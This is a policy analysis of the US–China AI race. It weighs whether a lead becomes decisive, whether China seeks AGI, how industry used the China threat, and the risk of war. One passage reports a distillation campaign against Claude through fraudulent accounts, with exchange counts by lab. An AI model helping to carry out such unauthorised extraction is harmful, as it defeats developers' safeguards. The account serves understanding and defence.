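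Those wars may be too demanding a test, because governing a hostile population is harder than, say, forcing a rival to shut down its data centres. But China is also far stronger than any of those opponents. Mateusz therefore separates the claim that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough, starting from where it is now, to justify the investment. Advocates of racing tend to treat these as one claim, but someone can accept the first and doubt the second.

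In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) defines an ordinary first-mover advantage as a head start that lasts for a limited time. It becomes a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

An American company that releases a model six months before any Chinese company can match it has a temporary lead. If the company can use the profits to buy enough chips to put its next model a year ahead and the one after that two years ahead, the lead is turning into an economic advantage. The lead is strategically decisive only if Washington could then make Beijing give in on matters where it would normally resist.

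### How a lead leaks away

Arbel and Tokson argue that the first country to reach advanced AI is unlikely to gain a lasting advantage. Countries will keep accumulating dangerous military AI capabilities, so a lead in one year does not end the contest. To win permanently, a country would have to use its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or force it to submit by credibly threatening annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think that if officials mean this by "winning", they should tell the public.

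This challenge to the rhetoric is fair, but like Max Scott's similar objection, it does not rule out a lead that keeps growing. To show that the gap will close, Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI know-how leaks from a leader to its rivals through publication, copying, hiring or theft. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built some of its models on Meta's openly available Llama. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

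Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, a kind that works through a problem at length before answering and gives better answers when it uses more compute at that stage. Researchers had long speculated that this might work. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release gave rivals the most important information, that the approach worked at scale, so they could pursue it knowing it was possible. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson add that the American lead had rested largely on chips, data and money, and that o1 shifted attention to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate as well as follow.

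The R1 example is good evidence that laboratories cannot keep this kind of secret for long, but weaker evidence that leads disappear. A follower that matches every advance four months late stays four months behind, and whether this matters depends on how much happens in four months. R1 also followed a product that OpenAI was already selling. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one would give its rivals much less to learn from.

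Distillation is one of the quickest forms of leakage. The developer of a weaker model sends a stronger one many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing it to Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. The legal publication Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar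 complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee.

Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, but Reuters reached a similar conclusion from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the documents show Chinese organisations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of American models.

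Alvin Graylin, the technology executive who has called the race a myth, thinks Americans exaggerate how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he notes that researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers and that American laboratories distil each other's models too. China does have plenty of talent of its own, but recent delays suggest that distillation has been important. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A leader can apparently slow leakage, which Arbel and Tokson's argument does not really allow for.

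Theft is a harder problem because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file, and whoever copies it has the model. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and that the laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. Some of the strongest believers in a decisive advantage also see this weakness. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China had a clear path to being competitive unless the laboratories drastically improved their security.

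### Customers switch easily, but few can build

Arbel and Tokson think the case for a lasting commercial lead is weaker still. A social network is hard to leave because everyone else is on it, but AI models have little of this effect, and users switch between them based on price and convenience. They cite a Google engineer's internal memo, "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", but accept that both sides have strong arguments.

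Graylin cites figures suggesting that a lead in AI may not last. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. He also says the Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year performed within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

But a market can be very hard for a new company to enter even when customers switch easily. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The technology analyst Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories' higher revenue lets them hire many of the world's best engineers, including Chinese ones. Several American companies may therefore compete fiercely with each other while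 the United States stays ahead. The lack of a monopoly is also weak evidence about military power, which is what the strong version of the premise is about.

### The advantage in chips

Arbel and Tokson name the two best counterexamples to their argument: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. The leaders in both industries have stayed ahead for decades. Both require enormous investment and know-how that engineers pick up in factories and can't easily write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, online access to models and hiring.

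This distinction is problematic because frontier models depend on advanced chips, which in turn depend on lithography. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that each country quickly learns or steals the other's better methods, so the quality of models depends mainly on compute, where America is ahead. If so, leaked ideas give both countries the same methods, but America has much more compute to use them with.

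Parrack puts the American advantage over China in compute at about nine to one, and Wang, writing in November 2026, puts it at roughly seven to one.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia holds about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Cottier and Bye used the number, type and size of the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably there.

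A 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison. That makes Horinger equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Horinger has about as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then.

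The comparison covers only two sites. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, a practice that a new American rule restricted from 19 November. The national ratios are rougher estimates but a better guide to the overall balance.

China will probably make many more chips in the next few years without catching up. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, projects that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to match Nvidia. One obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same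 period.

China's strongest advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's vast construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. But *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, points out that data centres cannot use that power without chips. It forecasts that China may make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if America enforces its restrictions robustly. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI progress does not take off until the 2030s. America's chip advantage thus supports the premise best if very advanced AI arrives soon.

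If America has seven to nine times as much compute as China, it is surprising that its models are only months ahead. Graylin put the gap at two to three months in the spring of 2026, while Jake Sullivan said six in October and Wang six to nine in November. Leakage and the diminishing returns to compute in research probably help explain why the lead is so small. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally good, this would make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of its compute advantage.

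Parrack expects compute to matter more once AI can do AI research. Extra chips now mainly allow more experiments, but they would then also run more AI researchers. The small lead of recent years may therefore not predict what happens after AI research is automated.

### When six months is worth five years

Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* describes a lead of a few months as practically a dead heat. That is reasonable if AI progress is steady, but recursive self-improvement could make it badly wrong.

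Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and automates AI research today, which makes its progress ten times as fast. China continues at the old speed for six months, until it reaches the same point, and then speeds up by the same amount. The table shows the American lead in years of progress at today's rate.

| Months from now | Lead if progress stays steady | Lead if automation speeds it up tenfold |
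|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 0.5 years | 2.75 years |
| 6 | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| 12 | 0.5 years | 5 years |

A lead of five years of progress, longer than the time since ChatGPT appeared, could matter a great deal in a war or a crisis. But the lead stops growing once China automates its research too, and China is still only six months behind in calendar time. The lead would keep growing only if America also improved faster than China after both had automated. If extra compute made America 1.9 times as fast as China, as in Parrack's estimate, it would gain nearly another five years of progress on China every calendar year.

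Arbel and Tokson doubt that such an advantage would last. They note that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that developers have tended to need to multiply compute for each equal gain in AI performance. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit progress. If automated research reached a limit after ten years' worth of progress, the United States would reach that limit in one year and China would catch up six months later.

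The suggestion that China would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves goes too far. If both countries' systems improved at the same speed and neither hit a ceiling, the gap would stay the same. Theft would close it much faster. A Chinese spy who copied the best American model in the third month would wipe out most of a lead of nearly three years.

Nobody knows how much self-improvement will accelerate AI progress. METR's estimate of how quickly AI systems become able to do longer tasks has roughly doubled since 2025, which is a real speed-up but well short of tenfold. Mateusz says that nobody knows what conditions self-improvement needs or what its limits are.

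Sytsma tries to work out what it would take for a lead to feed on itself. His model follows a leader and a follower as gaps open or close in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. Even without self-improvement, the gap can widen if use makes AI better and better AI leads to more use. When chips are plentiful, this happens if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Here β is how strongly use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and in use would shrink on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, the two feedbacks, β and ρ, are both 0.9 and both λs are 0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away. In another, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both λs are 0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

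Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. With a six-month head start and investors who respond quickly, the two economies moved back towards parity in about 20% of runs. In about 53%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining runs diverged more slowly. Across all the simulations, self-improvement was present in 96% of the extreme outcomes. It also made the lead much harder to reverse. Once the leader was five times richer, a strong attempt by the follower to hold the leader back prevented a hundredfold gap in about 93% of cases without self-improvement, but in only about 12% of cases with it.

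These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma chose wide ranges because so little is known, and more than half of the range for the technology gap already has the gap growing by itself. The top of that range depends on a guess that a quarter of the extra speed from automated research stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. The gap would then double about every 17 months, but if only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same formula would give a doubling time of more than six years. Arbel and Tokson in effect assume that the share is close to zero. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

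### From better AI to dominance

Graylin disputes the idea that the first to reach advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. He argues that there is no threshold at which AI becomes all-powerful, that withholding chips has not preserved the American lead, and that the race is not winner-take-all because models are becoming interchangeable.

Graylin's second argument has weakened since he made it. He reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its controls, but later estimates are mostly higher. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Graylin also cites the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, where they held four of the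 top six places in April, but that popularity reflects their low prices as much as their abilities.

Graylin is more persuasive about what happens after a breakthrough. An army needs models that it has tested, certified and built into its operations, and American certification for national security use can take over a year. Graylin mentions reports that the military planned its recent operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old. With delays that long, a six-month lead in the laboratory might never become a military advantage. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days would shorten the delay, but Graylin thinks even a lead in superintelligence could disappear within weeks or months unless Washington was willing to use the untested system in an all-out surprise attack.

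He also points to the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. The atomic bomb was plainly a revolutionary weapon, yet the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang similarly expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, so the advantage would have to be decisive immediately. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that the value of being first depends on the kind of conflict. Being first to the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second did much harm in the Cold War.

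Unlike atomic bombs, advanced AI may well help to design its successor. A four-year monopoly on AI that improved itself could therefore be worth far more than America's nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

### What the premise needs

The mild version of the premise, that being ahead brings economic and military benefits, is very likely true. Arbel and Tokson accept as much. The strong version needs all of the following:

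- AI has to take over most AI research and speed it up severalfold, without soon running short of chips, power or ideas.
- The leader has to keep improving faster than its rival after both have automated their research. America's compute makes this plausible, at least until China can make enough chips of its own.
- The leader has to stop its rival from copying or stealing what it has built. American laboratories have made distillation harder, but they are not yet secure against a determined foreign government.
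- The resulting technology has to be powerful enough to overcome a large, nuclear-armed state, which many specialists doubt. The leader also has to turn it into working weapons, or a believable threat, before the advantage fades.

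## Whether China is running the same race

The second premise of the case for racing is that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and would carry on if the United States slowed down. These two claims need separate evidence, because a government with little interest in superintelligence might still improve its models every year for commercial reasons, and one that badly wanted superintelligence might welcome a mutual slowdown if it thought it was losing.

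### Which race?

Colin Kahl disputes the first claim in a January 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs. He divides what Washington sees as one race into several contests: over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards the rest of the world uses, and over building AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. Leading in one does not automatically put a country ahead in the others. He thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and build it into machines and infrastructure.

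In Kahl's view, Trump had just made this outcome more likely by letting Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese models were already nearly as good as American ones at summarising documents, writing routine code and answering customers. With more good chips, Chinese companies could offer these models to far more people. Kahl wants the United States to prepare for a long competition and to talk to China about the risks they share.

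Under the dominance doctrine, though, the contest over frontier models would decide the other contests, because the best AI would design the best robots and factories. It is easier to show that the two countries have different strengths, as Kahl does, than to show that they have different aims.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal (Chan, 2026). In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a discussion recorded in June, he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." He meant that Chinese leaders take AI very seriously but want to use it in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, much as they once wanted to use the internet.

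R. David Edelman, the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, agreed with Chan that "race" oversimplifies. But he thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America, where he thought officials used it mostly to justify policies they already wanted. Most critics of the race story say the idea is more entrenched in America. Edelman was talking about technological competition in general, though, and he too thought China was pursuing applications while American laboratories pursued AGI.

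The White House may not be racing to AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, and David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. China is certainly competing in that race. *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a Daily Caller article that the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies carries on its website, argues that Beijing wants to spread its AI cheaply and efficiently rather than build the best AI, and treats this as the threat. A contest for customers is a good reason to subsidise exports or build power plants, but a much weaker reason to skip safety tests, because the loser can compete again later.

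### What Beijing does with its money and its rules

Transformer reports that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ plan of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has a cautious line about exploring "development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gain from such technologies more by using them widely than by developing them first.

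Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI, and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that they had found no sign of major Chinese investment in anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI. They found that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers regard today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They concluded that the race to AGI is between American companies.

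The spending figures fit this account. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Alvin Graylin estimated that China spends $50–80 billion a year and the United States more than a trillion. Chan didn't expect American spending to reach a trillion until 2027, but the gap is very large by either estimate.

Low spending is ambiguous evidence, however, because China cannot buy all the chips it wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. A China that wanted superintelligence but lacked compute would also economise, look for more efficient methods and sell the AI it already had. It would behave today much like a China with no such ambition, and the difference would show only once chips became plentiful.

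The history of DeepSeek is better evidence against a master plan. Graylin says that its founder ran a hedge fund, bought a large cluster of chips for trading, and turned to AI after the government restricted that kind of trading. He says officials took no interest in the company until its models became famous, then scolded the founder for giving such a good model away, and changed their minds when the rest of the world reacted well. Graylin also describes a food delivery company whose near-frontier model, trained on 50,000 Huawei chips, came as a surprise in 2026. He thinks the model began as the founder's side project.

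China also regulates AI more than the United States does. Developers must submit their models to the Cyberspace Administration before release, and Graylin says more than 700 have gone through. The checks cover political messaging as well as safety, and laboratories are liable for harm their models cause. A government trying to develop AI as fast as possible would probably not make several hundred models wait for approval, even if much of the delay is due to censorship.

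### The case that China wants AGI too

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument on the other side, using Chinese official documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan included research on general AI models. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition, and urged scientists to explore its uncharted frontiers. The city of Beijing helped set up an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures for reaching AGI by new paths. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". That September Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

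Jamestown mainly argues that adoption and frontier research support each other. Adoption sustains frontier research by bringing in revenue and keeping the public on the Communist Party's side. If that is right, Chan's evidence about factories and hospitals does not show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

Some of Jamestown's evidence depends on a definition of AGI so broad that it would also cover ordinary deployments, such as chatbots in American tax offices. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and Transformer notes that it suggests broad application more than a machine that rivals humans. Jamestown counts provincial competitions for applying general AI, some with cash prizes, as part of the AGI drive. It also reads the AI+ plan as making AGI a national benchmark, citing passages about agents and large models that it calls "AGI-adjacent".

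But a narrow definition of AGI can also mislead. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, both believe that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. The city's 2023 measures supported such research. American observers who classify all Chinese robotics work as AI adoption may therefore be mislabeling some AGI research.

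CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) examined Chinese policy through four lenses and found a "messy and still-developing mix". It concluded that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. This seems the fairest reading of the documents. It also means that the reassuring articles of 2025 are going out of date.

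Strong Chinese models have changed how even sceptics talk. Chan had said in June that the idea of a race "flattens everything". Five weeks later, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, told listeners that the US and China were in "arguably a bigger AI race" than OpenAI and Anthropic. He was explaining a news event to a general audience, so the remark is weak evidence that he changed his mind. A good model is evidence of ability, but companies build good models to make money, so it doesn't by itself show that China is racing the US.

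State support for chips is stronger evidence that Beijing is serious. Chan told the Brookings discussion that China is trying to reproduce almost the whole global semiconductor industry at home, from lithography machines to design software and specialised chemicals, which he thinks no country has attempted before. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan in investment. All this would be useful in a race to superintelligence, but it would be just as useful to a country that runs its hospitals and factories on AI and fears that Washington will cut off its supplies.

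Public documents would not reveal a secret programme. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, warned that the United States and its allies could not gather detailed enough information on Chinese AGI work to make sound decisions. The report is some years old, but Rendall and colleagues still add "at any rate in public" to their judgement that China is not obviously racing. A large hidden project would need many chips, along with power and cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. Beijing could more easily hide a change in how it uses data centres that outsiders already know about.

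### How the race story reached Washington

American officials are confident that China is racing, even though the evidence is mixed. *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, offers an explanation by tracing how technology companies used the threat of China to get what they wanted from government. Transformer published an article based largely on the paper. One of the paper's four authors wrote the article, and another is Transformer's editor.

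The article compares what companies told the public and Congress about China with what they were asking for at the time. It draws on testimony, advertisements, regulatory filings, lobbying campaigns, government contracts, and the careers and investments of people who moved between industry and government. It also quotes several China specialists.

In 2018, during a Senate hearing on Facebook's misuse of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Action Plan and cited China in support of every policy it requested, including looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025)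 records that Anthropic and Google also cited foreign competition in their submissions.

Companies have used the threat of China winning the AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China falls behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by selling them. Each recommends what suits its business, and at least one must be wrong about how the US should respond.

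This method can show when companies used the story and what they stood to gain, but not whether they believed it. The article concedes that some advocates are sincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness* and invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The article presents this as a sign that the race narrative was lucrative, but he probably believed his forecast, since he bet money on it.

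The best evidence of bad faith is a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch," but that official was inferring Altman's motive. Private messages from the companies would be better evidence, as would a count of how often firms invoked China when doing so hurt their interests. Looking only at cases where the argument helped them will always make it look like a tactic.

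Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and CSET, two of the institutions that, according to the article, shaped the Biden administration's thinking about an AGI race. The article therefore partly criticizes its own funder's grants, which makes it a little more credible.

American alarm about China's AI ambitions has a basis outside the industry, since it began in 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to check their claims about China, but it isn't evidence of what China is doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim, that the race to superintelligence is a fiction created almost entirely by American actors. Wu Yongming's speech made that claim harder to defend.

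### How believing in a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. American officials who believe that China is racing towards superintelligence cut off its access to chips and loosen their own rules. Chinese officials then see that the world's strongest power regards AI as decisive and wants to keep it from them. Those who always favoured self-reliance gain influence, and more money goes to frontier AI. American officials take the new spending as proof that they were right.

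The first half of this sequence has probably happened. Chan thinks the export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now but have pushed China to develop a chip industry that it might not have built otherwise. Edelman asked whether American restrictions had helped Beijing's economic nationalists become dominant when they otherwise would not have. He said Xi would have called for domestic chips anyway but might not have found the political support to pay for them, though "we may never know."

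American talk of a race also appears to affect people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

There is much less support for the second half, in which Beijing adopts superintelligence as a goal because Washington fears it already has. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links American restrictions to Chinese work on efficient models and software that gets more out of weaker chips. That is a change in how China builds AI, and its purpose may or may not have changed too. Beijing was also insisting on controlling core technologies by 2018, four years before the broad chip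 controls. Chinese talk of superintelligence grew after R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could compete near the frontier, and that success may have raised Chinese ambitions more than anything written in Washington.

If the argument is right, dropping the word "race" will not help much. Beijing can infer US intentions from the chip bans as easily as from speeches, and most of the former officials who dislike the word want to keep the bans.

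### If the United States slowed down

Graylin is the bluntest critic of the premise's second claim. He says that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic would like to slow down but think China would not, and he cites Chinese regulation as proof that they are wrong. But registering models and punishing harm are different from limiting what models can do, and Graylin himself says the rules have not slowed Chinese companies much. His evidence is useful against the third premise, that regulation harms America more than China, but is of little use in predicting how China would respond to an American slowdown.

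Beijing's reaction to Dario Amodei's appeal also did not settle whether China is running the same race. Besides the charge of fearmongering, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned on 14 September 2026 that "confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. In June the ministry had similarly said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between great powers, according to *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. The Commerce Ministry was harsher on 9 September, when it responded to American accusations about distillation. It accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

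*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that rules for AI should not lock in existing advantages. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that the United States would not constrain China's progress. The article also mentioned the condition in Amodei's proposal that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China.

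That condition makes the Chinese response hard to interpret. A government would reject an offer to stay permanently in second place whether it was racing for superintelligence or only wanted better factories. None of these officials or experts revealed what China would do if the United States slowed down without asking for anything in return.

China would almost certainly keep developing AI if the United States paused. Graylin counts ten or twelve Chinese laboratories near the frontier, in a market that cannot support them all, and any that stopped because an American rival had would risk going out of business. The American lead is about six months, so ordinary commercial progress would be enough for China to catch up during a long pause. The critics can therefore be right that China is not racing to superintelligence while the premise's second claim still holds in a modest form.

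If American frontier AI development slowed, Chinese laboratories would also have less to copy, and Z.AI's trouble once distillation became harder suggests that this would matter. Some influential people in China have their own reasons for caution. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, includes a Chinese expert's warning of existential risk once large models begin to deceive. How much such people influence Xi is unknown.

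### Signs of a racing China

One would expect China to produce good models and cheap models, subsidize chips and use slogans about winning whether or not it was racing for superintelligence. The signs in the table are more useful because they would differ depending on whether China wanted to reach superintelligence first or mainly wanted growth.

| What to watch | What a racing China would do | What observers have found |
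|---|---|---|
| Compute | Pool scarce chips for the largest training runs of one or two laboratories | Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise compute |
| Openness | Keep its best models and methods secret | Many leading laboratories publish their models, though Graylin says ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba keep some or all of theirs closed |
| Regulation | Exempt frontier laboratories from checks before release | The checks continue |
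| Researchers | Restrict their travel and draft them into state projects | Amadori and colleagues cite a report that China told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States |
| The American lead | Treat it as an emergency | Protests and trade disputes, but no crisis |

The last row comes from a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a CNAS event in 2025. Krejsa said that if Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, he ought to find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable", and asked why it had not destabilised relations more. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, took the question as a sign of how differently the two countries think about AI. Alternatively, Beijing might believe the laboratories and be hiding its alarm while it catches up, but it would then have a strong reason to concentrate its chips, and nobody has seen it do so.

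Travel advice and closed models are weak signals on their own, since fear of espionage can explain the first and the wish to make money can explain the second. A sudden concentration of chips, combined with an exemption from the release rules, would be much stronger evidence. CNAS recommends that Washington build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. Such a system could detect a concentration of chips. It would also help test the claim about an American slowdown, because analysts could compare Chinese training runs before and after one.

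## Whether a race makes war more likely

In his version of the fourth premise, Pete Hegseth weighs the danger of moving too slowly against the danger of imperfect alignment. He leaves out the chance that the race itself leads to a war between two nuclear powers. Such a war could harm the United States more than losing the race would, so the premise holds only if that chance is very small.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give the fullest recent account of how a race could lead to war. They accept that AI may also promote peace by bringing enough growth to ease old conflicts, helping to monitor arms control agreements, and sparing leaders some of the errors they make under stress. But the superpowers took decades to work out how to manage the risk of nuclear war, and nobody has yet done the same for AI that is more capable than people.

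### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race. One builds weapons to defend itself. The other cannot be sure what the weapons are for, assumes the worst and builds its own, which seems to confirm its rival's fears. Both are then less secure despite having more weapons, and each may think it should fight now rather than face a stronger enemy later. Jervis thought this problem was most severe when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

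It is very hard to tell peaceful or defensive uses of AI from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker, and a data centre looks the same whether people use it to design drugs or weapons. The political scientist Sarah Kreps adds that outsiders can count missiles but can't easily measure progress in AI, which lies in datasets, private code and closed compute clusters. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned.

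A public exchange in September 2026 resembled the start of a security dilemma. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, had recommended that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. On 4 September he said that the Pentagon and other agencies should work out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures, which could include military strikes on Chinese data centres. The next day Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war, retaliate against the American homeland and keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported both men's remarks in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). Stokes admitted that strikes could lead to all-out war, and Hu said he wanted to deter a war, not start one.

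Both men are commentators who do not speak for their governments, and their dispute is far from an arms race. But each recommended what he considered a precaution, and in doing so gave the other country a reason to prepare for the worst.

### Attacking before it is too late

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be in a worse position later. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is an example. In an AI race, the side falling behind might attack its rival's data centres or power supply before the rival's lead became permanent.

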